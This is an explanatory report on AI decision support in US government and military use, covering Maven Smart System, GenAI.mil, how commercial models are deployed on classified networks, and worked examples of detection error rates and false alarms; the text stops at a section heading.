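# AI in government decision support, logistics and data analysis: reliability, oversight and accountability

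## What counts as AI decision support in government?

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather, analyse and present information, or to recommend options, for a person who makes the decision. Governments use these systems to sort intelligence, schedule repairs, plan deliveries, rank cases and draft briefings. The decision-maker may be a commander choosing between plans, a supply officer approving an order, or a social worker deciding whether to look into a family. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from the Defense Department.

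*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of the field, sorts these systems into three types that often overlap within one product. Descriptive systems collect and organise past data, predictive systems estimate what is likely to happen, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. For a fleet of 60 trucks, a descriptive system might report that 40 are running, a predictive one might estimate that six of those 40 will probably break down this month, and a prescriptive one might recommend that the workshop service those six first. The workshop chief stays in charge in all three cases, but a prescriptive system has already done much of the weighing of options before she reads its recommendation.

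### Where support ends

With decision support, unlike with an autonomous system, a person decides before anything happens. US policy draws that line most carefully for weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition covers weapons that an operator can override but does not have to approve for each engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, can engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A decision support system may have no connection to a weapon. It produces a map, a list, a plan or a page of text, which has no effect until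 someone acts on it.

Officials often make the boundary sound firmer than it is. US policy does not require a human to be "in the loop" for autonomous weapons, although officials cite such a rule, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Practice may also change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine now contrasts today's systems, where a human initiates actions, with future ones where AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, fit the existing definitions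 badly. The definitions concern the weapon, and an agent may do its work well before anyone aims one. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026.

Civilian agencies face the same boundary between supporting a decision and making it, though they don't have elaborate terms for it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California in which programmers wrote the eligibility rules into code and caseworkers often reviewed sample outputs before the results became final. In practice, the software decided the case of any applicant outside the sample.

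### The kinds of tool

"AI" covers techniques that work and fail in different ways. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military system often doesn't apply to another, and that debates should avoid the word wherever possible. A single product may well combine several of these techniques. Palantir, a US software company, describes its MetaConstellation platform as combining object detection in imagery, text analysis, user-defined alerts and questions in plain English.

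Image recognition starts from pictures that people have labelled "truck", "launcher" or "building". Developers adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of settings, until its labels match the human ones. Given a new picture, the network returns a label and usually a confidence score. The label can be wrong even when the score is high, and a network trained on images of tanks in European winter scenes may miss tanks in a desert. Similar methods work on radar, sound and intercepted communications.

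Statistical prediction estimates an unknown from recorded facts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool rates the risk of child abuse or neglect in a family from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, which gives each recorded fact a weight, adds the weighted facts into a total z, and converts z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An auditor can read the weights to see which facts raise a score, which is much harder with a neural network. In both cases the weights come from past records, so any inequality in those records can pass into the score.

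Optimisation need not involve learning. Someone states a goal and a set of constraints, and an algorithm searches for the best schedule or route that satisfies them. Suppose x(i,j) is the number of pallets to send from depot i to unit j, and c(i,j) is the hours each pallet takes. The program looks for the values of x that minimise the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j), provided that no depot ships more than it holds and every unit gets what it needs. The plan is optimal only for the numbers entered, so if a bridge has fallen and nobody has updated c, the plan may still route trucks over it.

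A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. By repeating this prediction, it can answer questions, summarise and draft text. Its characteristic fault is hallucination, which means producing a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to guide business owners through local regulation, gave the false answer that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

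An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal. It picks a step, such as querying a database, then uses the result to pick the next one. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines so that it can handle complicated queries by drawing on the state's data systems. Rystrøm and colleagues note that because an agent acts before it gives a finished answer, checking that answer is not enough, and someone must be able to watch and interrupt the agent while it runs.

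### One ammunition request, six functions

*Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes what a complete system does for its users in terms of six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). One of its two case studies, ammunition resupply for US Army artillery, shows how these functions would work together on an ordinary request. The case study is a proposal, and no such system exists yet.

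When a battalion has fired more shells than it expected and will run short tomorrow, its staff currently send a logistics status report listing stocks, consumption and projected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. Planners check the report and coordinate by voice, email and chat, with much of the information in spreadsheets and slides. In the proposed system, the report would go straight into a common data store, along with depot inventories, available trucks and crews, road conditions and the fire missions planned for the coming days. This ingest function is the weak point because the status reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

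The system would use that store to generate information suited to each user's job. A logistics planner would get a list of the units most likely to run out, with options for resupplying them. The enable function would let the planner build her own display, perhaps one that sorts units by hours of fire remaining and marks the roads within enemy range. Automation would handle the paperwork by drafting an ammunition order, revising it as guns fire and plans change, and keeping it ready for the commander to review and send. An optimisation program like those parcel companies run every day would work out the deliveries.

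The sharing function shows the same current information to the battalion, the supply point, the transport unit and the commanders whose ground the trucks will cross, filtered by classification and need to know. The interface function sends the approved order directly to the Army's existing logistics software, so nobody has to retype it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set a demanding standard by treating all six functions as defining features. A chatbot that only summarises case files would not meet it, yet an official who relies on the summary is in much the same position as the ammunition planner, so the broader definition at the start is more useful for government as a whole. The AI component can also be modest, as in the resupply case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the hard part to be getting the data out of individual units, and they want to limit language models to narrow tasks.

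### From decision trees to language models

Decision support systems date from the 1970s. According to Wood and colleagues, the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, chains of questions in which each answer determines the next, and developers gradually built more expert knowledge into them. Such rules always return the same output for the same input. In the 1980s the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which contained expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules. When operators switched on the relevant mode, Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, so rule-based systems were already automating some decisions as well as supporting them.

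Machine learning replaced much of the rule-writing with training on data. The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 under Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work. Analysts were reviewing drone video manually, and by 2019 the footage from the Middle East exceeded 4 million hours. Thousands of people labelled and prepared the data used to train Maven's algorithms to find objects. By the end of 2017, US units were using the algorithms against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018.

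The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that commands use to combine data and plan operations, in August 2020. The test went rather poorly. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That comparison does not measure accuracy. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences.

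General language models then expanded the users from specialist teams to almost anyone with a desk job. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, in December 2025, and in June 2026 it announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting.

### Civilian uses

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes an inventory of federal AI uses. It lists 3,611 for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article reports 105% growth over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% because it starts from a larger 2024 total. Agencies report their own uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the Defense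 Department and the intelligence agencies from certifying their use of ordinary commercial AI products, so the public count is a poor measure of AI use at those agencies.

In the inventory, 170 Justice Department uses support law enforcement, and 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs support health care. A typical task is triage, as at FBI field offices, where machine learning sorts threats so that staff can deal with the most urgent first. About half of the Social Security Administration's entries help to deliver services and process benefits. Military departments have similar office work. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on October 7, 2026, that AI was being tried for classifying and handling documents. This counts as decision support if an official confirms each marking, but it is closer to automation if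 the software's marking stands until somebody objects.

### How a recommendation shapes a decision

Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role. The software may instead weaken that role, and they worry about commanders who become "rubber stamps". The ammunition request shows how that could happen without anyone giving up formal authority.

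The system selects the facts the planner sees. If a battalion under-reports its stocks, it rises up the list of shortages, and the planner has no sign of the mistake unless she calls the unit. The system also ranks the options, and the way they are presented affects what people choose. A planner may choose a different delivery plan when the list is sorted by speed than when it is sorted by danger to the drivers. In triage, the ranking alone can decide the outcome, because a tip at the bottom of the queue may never reach an agent. US civilian rules are not well suited to catching this influence. They reserve "high-impact" status for AI that forms "the principal basis" for an outcome. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 uses from the stricter category, including the FBI's threat triage. In more than half of those cases, the stated reason was that the tool was not the principal basis.

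When a plan takes only minutes to produce, a headquarters can use the hours saved to examine it and try alternatives, or to issue more orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect pressure to issue more orders, because leaders who see a system move information quickly may underestimate the people and time that judgement still needs.

These systems should be compared with human staff work, which also filters information. Staff officers have always chosen what the commander reads, and their methods fail too. A planner working from an old copy of a target list can send aircraft against a site that has since moved to the no-strike list. Shared, current data would prevent some of those errors, but one faulty feed into a shared system misleads every headquarters at once. It is also harder to find out what a neural network's ranking left out, and why, than to ask a staff officer the same question.

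### Checking the output and answering for it

The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines an AI output before anyone acts on it. Review is effective only if that person can detect an error and stop the action, which requires time, authority and access to the underlying data. An officer who receives only the finished ammunition order can check its arithmetic but not whether the battalion counted its shells correctly.

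Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the absence of a warning instead of checking for oneself, weakens review. When a route map shows no warning about a bridge, for example, a busy planner is likely to assume that the bridge is standing. A related habit is assuming that the system has already cross-checked everything.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. Years of successfully routing parcel deliveries on public roads provide assurance that a program is fit for that use, but not for routing convoys under fire. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies using language models may be tempted to rely on the developer's general test scores instead of testing the model on their own task.

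Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When AI has informed the decision, those who might have to answer for it include the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the company that built it. If programmers wrote the system's rules by hand, an investigator can look for the faulty line of code, but with a commercial language model the agency may not be able to tell whether a bad answer came from the training data, the model's design or the wording of the official's question.

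## How does a commercial AI model get onto a classified network?

When someone at home asks ChatGPT a question, the text travels over the internet to a data centre, where the model produces an answer. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the public internet, so the government needs a copy of the model inside its own protected systems. Officials must find an accredited place to host it, review its security, authorise it, connect it to data and decide who may use it. They must repeat some of this work whenever the model changes.

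### Hosting and Impact Levels

The Defense Department assigns cloud systems Impact Levels based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which can include procurement files and technical drawings. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and level 7 supports "highly restricted data", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks*. A company cleared for level 5 must qualify separately for level 6.

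The military version of ChatGPT runs at level 5 in a government cloud. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the data will stay in the government environment and that it won't use the data to train its "public or commercial models". That wording doesn't rule out training a version that only the government uses.

### Authority to operate

Before a system goes live on a network, an official must decide whether its security risk is acceptable there, a decision called the authority to operate. The evidence covers matters such as who can reach the data and whether any component has a known flaw. Because the review concerns the safety of the network, a system can pass and still give false answers, so its answers need a separate check.

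Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, describing authority to operate as one of the "clear bottlenecks". He said that going from a broad agency announcement to authority to operate "could be 18 months". A broad agency announcement is a public call for proposals, so his estimate includes choosing a vendor and signing a contract as well as the security review. He didn't say how long the process takes on average.

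ChatGPT took 203 days to go from announcement to launch on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, where it is limited to unclassified work. OpenAI announced the product on February 9, 2026, and in June expected to launch it in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. It launched on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

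Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the process to go much faster. His January 2026 strategy memo tells buyers to favour vendors whose latest models can reach the military within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth also created a "barrier removal SWAT team" that may waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute, according to a War Department news article. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the memo also calls for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts an authorisation that another part has already granted. This saves duplicate work when two networks are alike, but the accepting office also inherits anything the original reviewers missed.

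Another approach is to have AI do the paperwork. Stanley's office is piloting agents that draft compliance documents, and the Army has built a platform called Project Gatekeeper. A vendor connects its code to Army-run software, which scans it, applies security checks and assembles the evidence for an approval decision. A government official still accepts or rejects the risk, according to MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026, but the Army had not yet added the advanced AI models meant to speed up the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

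Automated scans should find known flaws in ordinary software sooner. They help less with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings and can't be worked out by reading its code. An official who receives an AI-written approval package also needs the time and expertise to question it.

### Connecting data and controlling access

A newly installed model has no information about this morning's fuel stocks or last night's intelligence reports until engineers connect it to the systems that do. Hegseth's memo, from the Department of War (2026), gave the military services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and the means of reaching it "across all classification levels". By October 2026 the Pentagon's central data effort covered 800 sources and reached about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission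 AI*. But connecting a model to data doesn't make the data consistent. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, is still standardising its offices' practices and trying to settle on one authoritative source.

A person's clearance then sets the highest level of information she may see, and need to know limits her to what her job requires. Palantir's Maven Smart System enforces clearances partly through separate networks. All personnel in the Marine commands covered by a new licence have been able to get Maven accounts since October 1, 2026, but only on the unclassified, secret or top secret networks they may already use, as The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* explains.

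Need to know is harder to enforce once AI can combine documents. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom gives a hypothetical example. A logistics officer has legitimate access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans. She asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Permissions on the four sources would not have prevented this. Broadcom sells security software, so Lee has a commercial interest in the problem, but the problem is real. Human analysts can create it too, but AI combines documents so quickly that it can happen by accident.

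Document markings also determine which networks and people may receive a document. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. The first small deployment is due within six months. If it succeeds, Feinberg wants the system to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, according to Lawrence. The current manual process produces frequent errors and has left a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

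Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce over-classification, which keeps useful information from allies. He also warned that it could misclassify material faster, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from several individually harmless releases. If the software gives a sensitive report too low a classification, every AI tool connected at that level may be able to use it before anyone notices.

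### How Maven Smart System fits together

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the most detailed public description of Maven's design, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The system starts with data feeds. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 of them in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and written documents, many in formats that other systems couldn't read. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

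Image recognition models search the video and pictures for objects. A yellow box appears around each possible target, and a human analyst can confirm or reject the label. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The detections appear on a map with information from the other feeds. After selecting a target, a user can compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, time and fuel, and an algorithm ranks the choices. The user can then order the strike from the same screen.

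The language model is a separate component that Maven accesses through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects the model to Maven's data and tools. With Maven Threads, for example, a user can upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with particular data and tools, and another feature helps staff process requests to share intelligence with allies.

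A language model can also analyse the image detections. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. But if the model receives only the labels, it cannot detect that a lorry has been mislabelled as a "launcher". The mistake would then appear in a fluent summary, where a reader might find it harder to spot than in the original image.

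### Reading secrets and training on them

A language model can use a classified document without being trained on it. Suppose an analyst asks about activity at a port. The software searches the files she is allowed to see and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. The model then uses those passages to write an answer. The model's weights, the numerical settings fixed during training, don't change. The documents stay in their original store, though a copy of the exchange may remain in a log. If the analyst changes jobs, an administrator can cut off her access to those files.

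To train a model on the documents, developers run large numbers of reports through it and adjust its settings, called weights, until it predicts their contents better. This could make the model more fluent in military abbreviations and more useful for specialised analysis. It also leaves traces of the reports throughout the weights, with no index showing where any particular fact is. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

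That creates a leakage risk inside the government as well as outside it. A user might have a need to know for one of two secret programmes but not the other. If the model only reads documents on request, the software can withhold the other programme's files. If the model has been trained on reports from both, there is no file to withhold, and the right question might bring out a protected fact. An output filter can look for exact passages but is much less likely to catch a paraphrase. Removing a report from the model later is also difficult, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it.

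The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan the Pentagon was discussing in March 2026. A copy of a company's model would train on classified data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials intended to experiment first with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

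Those controls mainly protect the data from the company and from outsiders. To prevent leaks between government users, the department would also have to limit each trained model to people entitled to see everything in its training set, or keep separate models for separate groups. Defense One reported that Stanley later told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the department would customise commercial models with its own data. That data would not necessarily be classified.

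### What was in use by December 2026

Maven spread first, when a five-year contract in May 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so the larger figure depends on that claim being accurate.

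GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. All three are at level 5. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the portal, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That count includes anyone who has ever used the portal, so the number of regular users is probably lower.

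On March 9, 2026, Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a "program of record" by the end of September. Such a programme is formally approved and has its own place in the budget, which makes its funding more stable and the system harder to abandon. Feinberg transferred oversight from NGA, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and gave future contracting to the Army, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform.

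In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle to bring their AI technology to level 6 and 7 networks. The announcement gave no deployment date, and later accounts sometimes confuse the agreements with working systems. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes technology from most of these companies as already operating on GenAI.mil at levels 6 and 7, but also quotes Stanley as still "looking at" higher classification levels for the portal. His remark fits better with the August launches at level 5 than with that description.

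Several companies' models now appear to be in classified use outside the portal. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the Pentagon supplier Palantir, said in October that the department was relying on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The status of the Pentagon's Agent Network is less certain. Its agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, but they had still to undergo testing when the network launched in June, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

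The Chief Digital and AI Office, which is responsible for much of this, became the Super Intelligence Office in November because President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The new name does not indicate a technical advance. Stanley still leads the office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that it is keeping its existing programmes, including Maven and the War Data Platform, the department's shared data system.

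It has become harder to find out who runs those programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only Stanley and his deputy, and that in late November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the Pentagon had named as director in August, no longer held the post.

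### What isolation costs

The developer of a public chatbot can study bad answers, look for misuse and correct faults quickly. On a classified network, the developer sees far less of what users ask and how they act on the replies. Staff without clearances can't examine a problem even when the customer wants their help. According to Clubic, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June 2026 that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in a US strike on an Iranian school.

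Updates also arrive late, and useful features may be missing. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an inbox or other programs and didn't let users build agents, but Stanley has counted more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal. The department may be counting simple assistants with saved instructions, while the official wanted software that could act across other systems. Slower updates do help testers, who have time to learn a version's faults when it stays fixed for months.

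Replacing a model takes more work than updating one. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Maven's language features depended on Claude. After a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over permitted uses, Trump gave agencies six months from late February 2026 to stop using Claude. On September 10, about two weeks after that period ended, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven's share had moved "months ago". Earlier in the year, he had said that he couldn't simply turn on other models because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on".

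Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, and the layer between Maven and the language model lets engineers replace the model without rebuilding the map or the data feeds. They still have to install the new model on each network, get it approved and repeat the tests of its answers, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, but neither preference nor speed shows which model makes fewer mistakes.

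Nemotron can reduce this dependence because Nvidia publishes the model's weights, so the government can keep a copy and go on running it even if Nvidia ends its support. Each new version would still have to be installed, authorised and tested on every classified network that uses it.

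## How reliable is AI at analysing intelligence and other data?

A model that has passed its security review and runs quickly can still be wrong in four ways. The input data may be old or missing, the model may misread good data, it may invent something, or its answer may come with more confidence than its record justifies. Users can see some of these errors much more easily than others, and a single accuracy percentage usually measures only one of them.

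### Four sources of error

An AI model can read its data perfectly and still give a wrong answer if the data is out of date. For example, a ten-year-old database entry may list a walled compound as a military base even though the army has since moved out. A careful person with the same file would make the same mistake. An analyst can catch the error if the screen shows the entry's date, but she can't see a newer report that never reached the system. Outdated intelligence reportedly lay behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, according to Air Force Times. An enemy can also deliberately corrupt the input, for example by spoofing a sensor (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*).

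Even when a picture is up to date, a model may label a row of delivery vans as military trucks. Such errors happen when new pictures differ from the training pictures, when the object is small or hidden, or when people labelled the training pictures incorrectly. The journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the military services, whose labels were inconsistent, and that some of them wrote expletives on the imagery when they got fed up. An analyst who opens the picture can often see that a label is wrong, but she can't tell from a symbol on a map. If the model misses a vehicle, the map has no symbol for her to check.

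Invented details are mostly a problem with language models. These models generate likely text, and a sentence about a military base is likely to name the unit stationed there, so a model may name one even when none of the documents does. The false sentence looks just like the true ones around it, and the analyst can find it only by checking the documents.

The fourth error concerns the confidence score. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels it scores at 90% are right. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting tool that was about 25% accurate in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. If both figures refer to individual detections, someone reading 100 of them would have expected about 10 errors and got about 75. Simpson's explanation was that the tool had been trained on the wrong data. A network uses the same settings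 to compute the label and the score, so an image that causes a wrong label can easily cause a misleading score too. An analyst can't tell whether the scores are reliable until someone has checked a large number of scored labels against the truth.

NGA, the satellite imagery agency, puts a notice on its AI-generated intelligence products stating that the contents have "not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The notice is useful to a commander who would otherwise assume that an analyst had looked at the product, but it doesn't show how likely the product is to be wrong or which of the four errors to look for.

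### How well does Maven recognise objects?

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that when the Maven team first used its algorithms on drone video in Somalia at the end of 2017, special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, the operators later found that the models could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, but more than half of the detections were still wrong.

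The figures people usually quote are Pentagon data on Maven, which Bloomberg published in 2024. The system correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report. These figures are now out of date, and they were ambiguous even when published. "Correctly identified 60%" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 real objects or that 60 of every 100 labels were right, and a detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

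The drop in bad conditions fits with what Manson learned about using the algorithms in new places. Much of the early training video came from the Middle East. Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the team collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the algorithms.

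So the error could be fixed, but only after the war had started and new pictures had come in. That is a problem for a military that wants AI mainly for speed in the opening days. Since 2023, the Pentagon has been collecting images of Chinese vessels to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. The resulting model recognised a Chinese destroyer well enough for officials to demonstrate it to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the work at sea had run into many problems and that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". Some vessels carry only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

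NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* is more positive, listing among Maven's successes that the agency has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures, conditions or object types. This claim and Manson's account could both be true, since a model may be better than people at spotting trucks in clear desert air but worse at spotting ships in rough water. But Manson also found that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it lacked a baseline for human performance. The 84% figure is therefore best read as a result for one group of analysts on one set of tests. No newer official percentage appears to be public.

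The agency's leaders have been more willing to publish speeds than error rates. In Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the delay before Maven's models produced a result had improved by 80% in a year. He called the ability to distinguish combatants from non-combatants vital, but said the best measure of progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, which doesn't show whether the conclusion is correct. NGA had also accredited two models under its own new standards by then, which is more relevant to accuracy, but Whitworth gave no error rates for either.

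Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. At an airport, a face fills about 80% of the camera's view and the person is cooperating. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth said that NGA is looking from space for objects that take up roughly two hundred-thousandths of one percent of the picture, though he warned that he had blurred the exact figure. That would be about 20 pixels in an image of 100 million. The objects' owners are also often trying to hide them. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against forces in the open.

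Users sometimes notice when an algorithm becomes less accurate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. They could judge accuracy because they were looking at the same scenes as the algorithm. An officer at a distant headquarters who receives only the detections has much less information for judging whether they are correct.

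### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the objects it is meant to find are rare. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles appear in a day's imagery and 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector that finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its 585 alarms would be right.

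More generally, let p be the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, s the proportion of launchers that the detector finds, and f the proportion of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alarms that are right is then

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

In the example, p is 0.01, s is 0.9 and f is 0.05. If one vehicle in ten were a launcher, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one in a thousand were, fewer than 2% would be. Moving the detector from a missile base to an ordinary motorway would therefore make its alarms much less reliable, even if the light, the weather and the software stayed the same.

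The vendor could truthfully describe this detector as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. But a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate by the same measure, so an accuracy percentage alone means little for an intelligence tool. A buyer also needs to know what proportion of real objects the tool finds, what proportion of its alarms are right, and how common the objects were in the test.

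Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence score before the detector raises one, but it will then miss more launchers. Analysts searching a large area for anything suspicious might accept several hundred false alarms to avoid missing a launcher, but nobody should accept that many in a list of bombing targets.

A second source helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a radar detector with the same error rates examines the 585 flagged vehicles. It would flag 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the 495 other vehicles, so about three-quarters of the vehicles flagged by both detectors would be launchers. The gain shrinks if a decoy fools both detectors or if both rely on the same outdated database. On a map that combines many feeds, one mistake can look like several independent reports.

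Forecasts are harder to score than detections. *Raven Sentry* describes a tool that helped US analysts in Afghanistan by predicting where attacks would take place. When troops respond to such a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the response may have prevented an attack.

### Imagery that nobody would otherwise view

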